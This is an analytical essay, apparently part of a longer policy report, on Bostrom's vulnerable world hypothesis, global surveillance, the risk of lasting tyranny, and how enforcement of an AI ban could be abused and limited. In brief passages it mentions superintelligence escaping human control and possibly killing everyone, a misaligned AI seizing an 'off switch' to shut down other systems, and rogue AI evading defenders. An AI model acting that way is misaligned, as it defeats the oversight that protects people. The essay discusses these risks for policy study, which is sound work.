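The vulnerable-world argument gives a reason for global surveillance, but it does not show that the benefits would outweigh the danger of a tyranny that nobody could remove. The argument is strongest for technologies that would let a few people with ordinary equipment devastate civilization. As long as the most dangerous AI systems need large clusters of chips, the argument supports closely watching a few companies and governments. It would support watching everyone only if people could build such systems on common hardware.

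The argument comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a well-known paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Controls on chips, files and researchers all leave gaps, and the paper tries to explain when closing almost every gap might be justified.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

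Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries. But some of the banned students would work out how to make a bomb, and people would hide some of the materials. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the state tries to keep control through paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

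Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold well below extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

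The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly condemn. Second, no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives, including many who act from self-interest and a few who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

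He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks that nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by who would cause the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | A few people who want mass destruction | Preventive policing |
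| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": the country that attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states that fear one another | Global governance |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C | Huge numbers of people who each do slight harm | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the Earth | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

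In the easy-nukes case, a tiny share of a large population could destroy many cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of 8.2 billion people, one in a million is 8,200. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent, the rest would destroy 82 cities. The attackers would not have to know one another or share a cause. Some might want revenge or a ransom, and others might only be curious.

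A weapon that is harder to make can still create this vulnerability if it does enough damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilization.

The safe-first-strike case can arise between governments with ordinary motives. Each might prefer that nobody attack, but fear that the other will attack first. That fear would remain even if both governments caught every criminal at home.

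### Preventive policing and the panopticon

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop technological development, but a complete stop would be unrealistic and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe. Another is to change people's motives, which seems infeasible on the scale required. The remaining two are policing good enough to stop almost any seriously illegal act before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have good reasons to refuse.

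Bostrom supports narrower limits on especially dangerous research, such as work on a laser method that could make uranium easier to enrich. A ban on autonomous AI would be a limit of this kind, and enforcing it worldwide would take some preventive policing and some global governance.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far policing could go. It is named after a prison design in which guards could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software continuously analyses the video and sound and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs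 them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how a government might use the system.

He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. For today's population, the total would be roughly $1.15 trillion a year. He assumes this future price and does not show that anyone could run the system for that amount. He adds that the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

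The panopticon would help AI inspectors get around encryption, because the tag's cameras would record what people type and what appears on their screens. But the tag monitors people, and an autonomous agent does most of its work when nobody is at the keyboard. An officer might see someone start a purchasing agent on Monday and learn nothing about the orders it places on Wednesday. To police agents, the state would also have to monitor the computers they run on.

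Bostrom suggests building such a system before anyone needs it and leaving it mostly unused. A government would need many years to build one, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a dangerous scientific result within days of its publication. He admits that even on standby, the system would make oppression more likely.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He does not conclude that the world should build the panopticon. He says the argument's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the opposing arguments, and warns readers not to infer that they are weak.

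For policing, the argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A plot to release a deadly germ would meet that condition, and a secret project to build an AI that could overthrow governments might too. The purchasing agent would not, because many people consider such agents useful and harmless. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little support to using surveillance to enforce a ban on all autonomous AI, since the public is divided on such a ban.

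Bostrom's requirement for global governance is only that someone be able to prevent the worst outcomes. A single superpower that could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would meet this in theory. Many people who want a treaty would find that alarming.

### Which kind of vulnerability is autonomous AI?

In a footnote, Bostrom groups a race to develop superintelligence with the safe-first-strike case. Even if no developer wants a disaster, the leader may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who would take greater risks. If the developers would launch even when fully coordinated, because they all wrongly believed the system was safe, the case would be closer to the physics experiment.

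As long as dangerous systems need large clusters, surveillance can focus on the people who control those clusters. This calls for data center inspections and agreements between a few governments, much like the MIRI draft. The need to monitor clusters does little to justify watching ordinary citizens. Bostrom doubts that more domestic surveillance would help in a contest between powerful states, and thinks it could make the danger worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

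A single everyday agent, such as one that handles purchasing, cannot devastate anything, but millions together might do serious damage, for example by gradually taking over decisions from humans. That would resemble the global warming example, in which the police can punish offenders afterwards and need not catch them all. A regulator could use fines and audits, and would not have to intercept every agent before it acted.

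The easy-nukes case would apply if someone could build or run a catastrophic AI on a few chips. Falling compute needs make this possible in principle. The number of dangerous people could then be larger than Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would choose to cause mass destruction, because unlike someone who destroys a city with a homemade nuclear bomb, an AI developer could cause a catastrophe by accident while sincerely expecting the system to obey.

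A rogue AI system running on cheap hardware would create this vulnerability only if it could also overcome the defenses of companies and governments with far more computing power and probably better AI. If defenders could usually contain such a system, the world would have a serious crime problem but would not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. Extending his argument from data centers to private computers therefore depends on whether defenders could do this.

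Bostrom's point about timing applies only partly to AI, because regulators can watch compute requirements fall and prepare, unless a sudden advance in methods leaves them too little time.

### The danger of lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. In the chapter, which he quotes in a post on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated worries about other disasters will become the excuse for creating a world government. He argues that those who want countries to unite against such threats should consider "that unification itself is the greater threat".

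Caplan's reasons are mainly historical. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), he writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao died. A regime that could choose reliable successors might avoid such changes.

A world government would also have no outside rivals. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, points out that no other state could overthrow such a regime or show its subjects a freer way to live, as the West did for people in the Soviet bloc. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could not leave even a democratic world state.

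No past regime has come close to this kind of dominance. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, such a regime would first have to control a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Advanced AI and surveillance might make that easier. The panopticon would give a regime much of what it needs to eliminate internal resistance, and global governance could remove outside competition.

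Bostrom accepts most of this. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He responds that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system runs, and could show officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to prevent mass destruction.

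The argument for building the system in calm times has some merit, since governments often adopt harsh measures after an attack. But the system would still exist during a later panic, and officials could then remove its limits within days. Bostrom quotes a similar warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who feared that home cameras used scrupulously for years would later fall into worse hands.

Caplan's case also depends on his view that the other dangers are small. He warns that governments have often made problems worse by treating them as intolerable, and gives the example of countries that waged "total war" on poverty and starved. But poverty is a poor guide to a technology that could kill a billion people the first time someone misused it, because a country fighting poverty has time to notice a failed policy and try another.

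### Technological antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that free and rapid progress may be the better protection. He thinks most dangerous inventions have an antidote that can also be invented. For example, better vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered disease much less deadly. Since nobody knows which invention will come next, he wants many people inventing at once, so that a danger and its antidote arrive together more often.

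Suppose the urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one danger and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes first in half of all cases. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together in about 9 percent of cases (9/99), and the danger still comes first in about 45 percent. Drawing more widely therefore helps only a little unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. Drawing faster would also shorten the wait for an antidote, but that would not help against a danger that does its damage within days.

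Tabarrok is more persuasive on what a world state might do with its power. He notes that states caused most of the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold, including the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population. To keep control, a global surveillance state would have reason to crush dissent, hold back inventions that could strengthen its opponents and develop dangerous weapons for itself. It would also need an AI that watches everyone and can summon armed officers, so a government that enforced a ban on autonomous AI this way would be building a system much like those it wanted to prevent.

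In a comment under the essay, a reader defends Bostrom. The reader argues that Bostrom calls continuous control of citizens necessary in a specific case, a biological technology that could kill billions, and never offers surveillance as a cure for everything. The reader adds that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. Bostrom also expects antidotes, and wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He disagrees with Tabarrok about cases in which protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. Tabarrok allows that moderate international policing of a few technologies might reduce risk.

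### How many people want a catastrophe?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether enough people would attempt mass destruction. Terrorists usually want something, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and probably less competent. They would also need the right knowledge and equipment. The essay adds that it already seems possible to do terrible things, yet disasters on this scale have not happened.

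The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more like the easy-nukes case and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom would reply that rarity is not very reassuring when the population is large and one attempt can do great harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. A first successful attack might also inspire others who would not otherwise have thought of it. The good record so far comes from a time when such weapons were hard to make, so it is weak evidence about a time when they might be easy to make. It does suggest that dangerous groups are less capable than people fear, which matters as long as an attack takes skill.

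*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also argues that surveillance has drawbacks even when it is honest, effective and democratic. People who know they are being watched may stop exploring unpopular ideas. A system that seems to work may lead governments to neglect other defences. Anyone who wants to cause harm would have a new way to do it, by getting a job in the surveillance administration. Bostrom concedes that people might become more guarded and conventional, but also expects benefits, such as less crime, milder punishments and more trust between strangers.

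### More modest measures

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, proposes two measures that need no panopticon. The first is to map possible technologies and the connections between them, so that researchers could see where the dangerous ones are and avoid them. Ćirković gives the example of a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the groups of parts work together.

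His other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want destruction. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many such people, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance gradually made states more totalitarian, it could radicalise more people and increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

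Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer to the second proposal. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the pool of willing attackers, would cut the risk from easy-nukes technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a given technology would need one willing attacker or many thousands to cause devastation. Halving the pool matters only if the number needed falls between the old size and the new. If the uncertainty spans four powers of ten, and each power of ten is equally likely, the chance that the number falls in that range is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent.

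The mapping proposal is close to Bostrom's own advice to slow dangerous research and speed up protective research. For AI, it has the same problem as reviewing research before publication, since a method's later effects are hard to predict. Surveillance plausibly radicalises people, but a novel is weak evidence of how much.

Ćirković presents both measures as additions to Bostrom's policies. He defends Bostrom against critics who accuse him of promoting totalitarianism, arguing that the measures in the paper grow with the size of the threat. He concedes that something like the panopticon could be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

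### Fifty years of risk

The dispute between Bostrom and Caplan comes down to two risks that people can compare. Nobody knows the true rates, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that without surveillance the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent. Over 50 years the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ = 22%

Suppose effective global surveillance cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, or 5 percent over 50 years, but adds a 0.2 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny, or about 10 percent over the same 50 years. The table adds two variations, one in which surveillance works badly and one in which inspectors monitor only large clusters.

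| Policy | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Yearly risk of tyranny | Catastrophe in 50 years | Tyranny in 50 years | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | 0.5% | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Effective global surveillance | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Ineffective global surveillance | 0.4% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Monitoring of large clusters only | 0.2% | 0.02% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |

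Effective surveillance lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points and raises the probability of tyranny by about 10. It is therefore worth having unless permanent tyranny is more than about 1.8 times as bad as the average catastrophe. The result depends mostly on how bad people think each outcome is, and above all on whether humanity could recover from it.

A catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold would be horrifying, but the survivors could rebuild. A permanent tyranny would allow no recovery, and 80,000 Hours notes that the philosopher Toby Ord counts such an enforced dystopia as an existential risk. Suppose that only one catastrophe in ten would be beyond recovery. Surveillance would then cut the 50-year risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe by 2 percentage points, from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, but raise the risk of permanent tyranny by nearly 10 points.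 If every catastrophe meant extinction, as some supporters of an AI ban fear, surveillance would be the better choice unless tyranny were much worse than extinction.

The 0.2 percent is also open to dispute. Caplan's 5 percent over a thousand years is about 0.005 percent a year if the risk is constant, a fortieth of the rate in the table. But his estimate is an average over many possible futures, most of which probably have no global surveillance. The table also assumes no risk of tyranny without surveillance. If a crisis would otherwise produce a harsher system, as Bostrom suggests, a planned system would add less risk of tyranny than the table shows, or even reduce that risk.

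For AI, the fairest comparison is between global surveillance and cluster monitoring. With the numbers in the table, cluster monitoring has a lower total risk because it prevents most catastrophes and gives officials much less power over ordinary people. It would lose that advantage if small hidden projects raised the yearly risk of catastrophe above about 0.28 percent, again counting both outcomes as equally bad.

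## How could the enforcement powers be abused, and what would limit them?

Officials could abuse the powers behind a ban by threatening to shut down someone's chips, passing on secrets from inspections, stretching the definition of banned research, sparing their allies, or keeping emergency powers after the emergency ends. Safeguards can make each of these abuses harder, and they work best when someone outside the enforcing agency, such as a judge or a rival government, can refuse to approve its actions. They would help least if the United States and China both wanted to abuse a power in the same way.

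### The critics' case

Controlling AI chips is a broader power than controlling uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a regulator can follow it from the mine to the power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so whoever decides which jobs may run on them has some power over every business, laboratory and public service that needs them.

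Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects a ban to create a monopoly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, he argues that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety would need a licensed group to do the building, perhaps a cartel of governments. The MIRI draft partly supports his argument. It would forbid both governments and companies to build superintelligence, but one possible condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored AI development project, so the cartel Ball describes might appear at the end of the ban.

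Tegmark replied that companies could show independent experts that their systems are safe, as drug makers do. Many companies would still do the research, but one agency would have a veto over all of them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the powers would keep growing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that controls on dangerous AI start to fail almost at once, because the methods are well known and freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. To keep the controls working, a government would have to restrict downloadable models and then online access to strong ones. Nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years, because enriched uranium remained hard to make, but each advance in AI would bring a demand for new restrictions. The result could be a permanent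 power over what people build, publish and study. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of these controls to say in advance where they would stop.

The MIRI draft gives only half an answer, since it spares existing open-weight models but lets the authorities keep lowering its limits.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) doubts that any global body could persuade every government to accept real-time monitoring of its scientists. He expects that trying to do so would lead to repressive controls on communication and movement, while rogue states would ignore the rules. In a later post, he accuses some policymakers of accepting authoritarian control of computing, which he considers a real existential risk, to avoid a hypothetical one.

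Thierer's criticism applies best to Bostrom's panopticon, which the MIRI draft does not propose. Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism applies directly to the draft. Their alternative is to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. That is a good answer to criminals who misuse AI, but it is less convincing against a system that could defeat every defender, which is what supporters of a ban fear. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves make society less resilient by concentrating corporate and government power.

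### Shutdown as leverage

Suppose a Brazilian bank runs its fraud checks on a registered cluster that the treaty's Council can disable remotely. Brazil then opposes the United States in a trade dispute, and an American official mentions that inspectors have doubts about the cluster. This could put pressure on Brazil even if nobody disables the cluster. The bank knows what a week without fraud checks would cost, and Brazil cannot show that the doubts are false because the evidence is secret.

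Two disputes in 2026 suggest that this is realistic. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ball told Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that the department tried to renegotiate these limits and Anthropic would not give them up. The department then cancelled the contract and designated Claude a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from at least some uses of it. Mounk noted that this label is usually for companies like Huawei that a foreign state effectively controls.

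The second dispute was over the Commerce Department's June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. Ten days earlier, the administration had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing, which it then imposed through export law.

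Customers could at least use other models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released one that anyone could download and run. A global ban would weaken this protection, because every large cluster that could run an alternative would be on the same register and might have the same switch.

Someone might also seize control of the "Off Switch" for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, lists among its open questions how to protect such a switch from illegitimate power grabs, hackers and a misaligned AI trying to shut down other systems.

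### Inspections as cover for spying

Inspectors have to learn a data center's layout, how its network is set up and often who its customers are to judge what happens there. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would both receive everything the inspectors found. Their intelligence agencies could search the findings for a competitor's methods or a way into the network, and their air forces could use them to choose targets.

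After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts and much of its equipment. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the commission's camera network and eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years without telling the commission.

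From 1996, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq intercepted radio traffic to learn how the security services were hiding evidence. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so what the inspectors learned about them could also help someone who wanted to overthrow him. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included these services.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it did not let any back in for almost four years. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly so that they would not answer to their home governments. The episode is strong evidence that a powerful state will exploit inspections if it can, and that exposure of the spying can damage the inspections. It is weaker evidence about how the United States and China would treat each other, because Iraq had just lost a war and could not inspect the United States in return, whereas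 China could expel American inspectors as soon as it caught one spying. Smaller countries would be in a position more like Iraq's.

### Stretching the definition

Scher and colleagues expect that the research restrictions may eventually cover other approaches to AI, if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence. This would let the ban keep up with new research, but an agency could also use it to expand its own authority. The agency might ban a method for resembling a forbidden one, then ban others for resembling that method. Researchers could not publish a defence of a banned method without describing it.

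American surveillance widened in a similar way after the September 2001 attacks. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a court for business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. In 2006 the court, which meets in secret, accepted that the phone records of millions of Americans were "relevant" to such investigations because a terrorist's calls might be among them. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. A federal oversight board later found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

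The Patriot Act also made it easier for police to search a home and tell the owner later. Supporters presented the act as a law against terrorism, but this power covered other crimes too. Of 11,129 requests for such searches in the 2013 fiscal year, 51 concerned terrorism and 9,401 concerned drugs.

American prosecutors stretched even the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, using it against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a doorknob to hurt her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The case was argued in open court, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover it. By contrast, the secret court that approved the phone program heard only from the government, and the program ran for years.

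### Enforcing the ban on some and not others

Suppose inspectors find the same violation at two companies. The first has friends in government and gets an exemption for medical research, while the second has its chips confiscated. If both case files are secret, the second company cannot show that officials treated it differently.

The same could happen between countries. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto action against an ally, and both could keep inspectors at a distance from their military data centers. Nuclear exporters have already relaxed their rules for a favored country. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main exporters, at American urging, exempted it from their ban on sales to such countries. India had not broken the treaty, but its good relations with Washington clearly helped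 it get the exemption.

An international agency can also lose its independence. In 2002 the United States organised a vote that dismissed José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bustani said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which might have weakened the case for war. American officials accused him of poor management. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

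Governments may also adopt only some parts of a plan. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but would require companies to publish their research so that others could build comparable systems. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could concentrate power by passing the ban without the publication requirement.

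### Emergencies that do not end

Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change to the limits lapses after only thirty days unless the Council approves it. The greater danger is that the Council approves the change and then keeps it. The change would be hard to reverse because the agency will have hired staff, companies will be selling it equipment, and any official who proposes to relax the rules will take the blame if something goes wrong.

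On 14 September 2001 President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over the attacks three days earlier. Presidents renewed it every year for more than two decades. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them with a notice, and the president can veto a resolution of Congress that would end them.

An AI ban could last even longer, because its supporters expect making superintelligence safe may take decades. Governments that enjoyed their new powers would also help decide whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to solve the problem of concentrated power before lifting the ban, but this condition would let those who hold that power prolong the ban.

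### The defenders' reply

Defenders of a ban point out that governments already police dangerous technologies without becoming tyrannies. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear treaties did. Another page on the site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, cites nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as partial precedents for checking compliance.

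The nuclear and chemical treaties are good evidence that inspection powers can stay limited. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants and chemical factories for decades, and this has not led democracies to search homes for uranium or read every chemist's mail. But these inspectors look for particular materials, so the precedent applies better to counting chips than to monitoring how they are used.

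Alexander compares the chip rules in Plan A with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. But he also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition brought no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. Whether enforcement of the chip rules was more like that for Xanax or cocaine would depend on how many people tried to evade them, and chip smuggling into China is already extensive.

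Alexander adds that much of the feared surveillance already exists. Banks know where their customers buy sandwiches, and OpenAI employees debated whether to report a Canadian user's violent chats to the police months before that user killed eight people. This is a fair criticism of people who notice only new proposals. But these examples also suggest that surveillance accumulates, so a modest addition could matter more than it would alone.

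If governments acted soon, they could monitor chips rather than citizens. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years, but says that governments could prevent this by stopping research now. This reply to the critics works for a ban on superintelligence if the research controls hold, but not for a ban on autonomous AI, because agents already run on small machines.

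The defenders' other main argument is that power could be more concentrated without a ban than under a treaty with two governments, inspectors and published rules. Scher and colleagues expect that without a ban, a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies, and that between one and ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, they could gain unrivalled military and economic power.

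This comparison of two dangers may be a good reason to accept the powers, but it does not make their abuse any less likely. The argument also holds only if superintelligence is coming and its owners could control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they could, since they expect such a system to escape control and perhaps kill everyone. Their case for the ban therefore rests mainly on the risk of extinction, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider much less pressing.

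The comparison also leaves out other choices. Ball wants private companies to keep the technology, subject to light regulation and liability for harm. In *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Ball's view that the only alternative to building superintelligence quickly is a global body with unchecked power. He reports another commentator's reply that governments already ban unsafe technologies without such a body. Plan A is meant as a middle course that would both cap progress and spread it. Its designers predict that in 2035 about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

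A ban on autonomous AI could make mass surveillance harder for governments. As Ball explained to Mounk, American law generally lets the government buy and analyse commercial data about citizens, and this mattered less when each analysis took an expensive expert. Millions of AI agents could follow everyone at almost no cost. A ban that covered the police and intelligence services would deny them those agents. But governments would probably insist on exempting national security, which would leave the state as the only lawful user of agents.

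### Narrow laws and warrants

Precise definitions mostly protect against officials stretching the law to cover other activities, and do nothing to prevent spying or threats. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a bill in the US Senate would at first have criminalised any distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that Congress passed required the offender to have knowingly aided a crime, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount. An AI law could likewise name the forbidden methods and require a vote of the legislature to add another. But evaders would then know exactly what remained legal, and new methods might spread faster than legislators could ban them.

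Warrants protect owners from searches meant to harass them. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant for an inspection if the owner objects, and a challenge inspection requires the same probable cause as a criminal search. A treaty with surprise inspections can therefore work alongside review by independent judges. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so the government can still hide its own sites.

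Judges are a weaker check on abuse when they hear only one side. The secret court that approved the phone program received more than 33,000 surveillance applications from 1979 to 2012 and refused 11. Its presiding judge later said that about a quarter of applications over three months in 2013 had changed substantially before approval, so the court was stricter than the refusals suggest. An AI court should include an independent lawyer who argues for the owner. Even then, a warrant controls who enters a building but does little to limit how inspectors later use what they saw. It gives no real protection in a country where judges obey the government.

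### Sharing the off switch

Shared control of shutdown is the best protection against threats from a single government, but how well it works depends on whether one government can order a shutdown alone. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips, so that neither could cheat. Either could then also threaten a chip owner with a shutdown. Requiring both to agree would make such threats harder to carry out, but it would let either government protect a dangerous project by refusing.

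Suppose each government has a 5 percent chance of wanting to misuse the switch against a particular company, and a 90 percent chance of wanting to stop a dangerous training run. If governments decide independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Who can shut down the chips | Chance of misuse | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two governments | 9.75% | 99% |
| Both governments together | 0.25% | 81% |
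| Any two of three governments | 0.7% | 97% |

The two-of-three rule performs well because no single government can misuse the switch or block its use. Scher and colleagues allow for more members on the Council, and a third one would ideally have no close tie to either superpower. But the figures depend heavily on the governments acting independently. If they always wanted the same companies shut down, requiring two signatures would leave the chance of misuse at 5 percent. The United States and China might well agree to hold back a third country whose AI industry threatened both of them. Shared control also would not stop a government from using its ordinary laws to bully companies at home.

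### Publication and expiry dates

Publishing inspection records would mainly expose selective enforcement. If the agency had to report how many sites it inspected, which companies it penalised and on what grounds, a company that lost its chips could compare its case with others. Congress required more openness about surveillance after the Snowden leaks, and official reports later showed that the FBI had searched one foreign-intelligence database for information on Americans roughly three million times in 2021. After new rules and much criticism, the number fell to about 57,000 in 2023. Publication probably helped, though it came years after many of the searches. Publication cannot prevent spying, and reports that revealed a data center's layout or security would make spying easier. The agency could publish statistics and penalties promptly and withhold technical details.

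Expiry dates force governments to justify old powers again. Congress set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it repeatedly. After the leaks, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and the section lapsed in 2020. The expiry date gave opponents a vote to fight over once they knew about the collection, though it did not end the abuse by itself. The emergency declared in 2001 had no such vote, because the president could renew it alone. An AI law should therefore lapse unless the legislature renews it.

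An expiry date also cannot remove equipment. If chips contain a remote shutdown feature, whoever holds the keys can still use it after the law lapses. The law would have to require the authorities to destroy the keys and let outsiders confirm that no copies remain, though the absence of copies is hard to prove. Supporters of a ban worry instead that a rival could prepare a forbidden training run and start it the morning after a vote to renew the ban fails. Ending the ban gradually, by raising training limits in steps over a year or two, would give other governments time to respond.

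## Can compliance be checked without exposing private data?

Inspectors could check how much training a declared data center does while learning little about the models or their data, but nobody has yet built a system that would hold up against a determined government. Several of the necessary methods have worked in small experiments since 2023. None can find an undeclared data center, and they reveal much less about a model's autonomy than about the size of its training run.

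Under the MIRI draft, an inspector mainly needs to know whether a training run stayed within its limit. The evidence is in the training code, data and weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A good inspection method would establish whether the run complied while revealing as little else as possible.

### Sealed declarations

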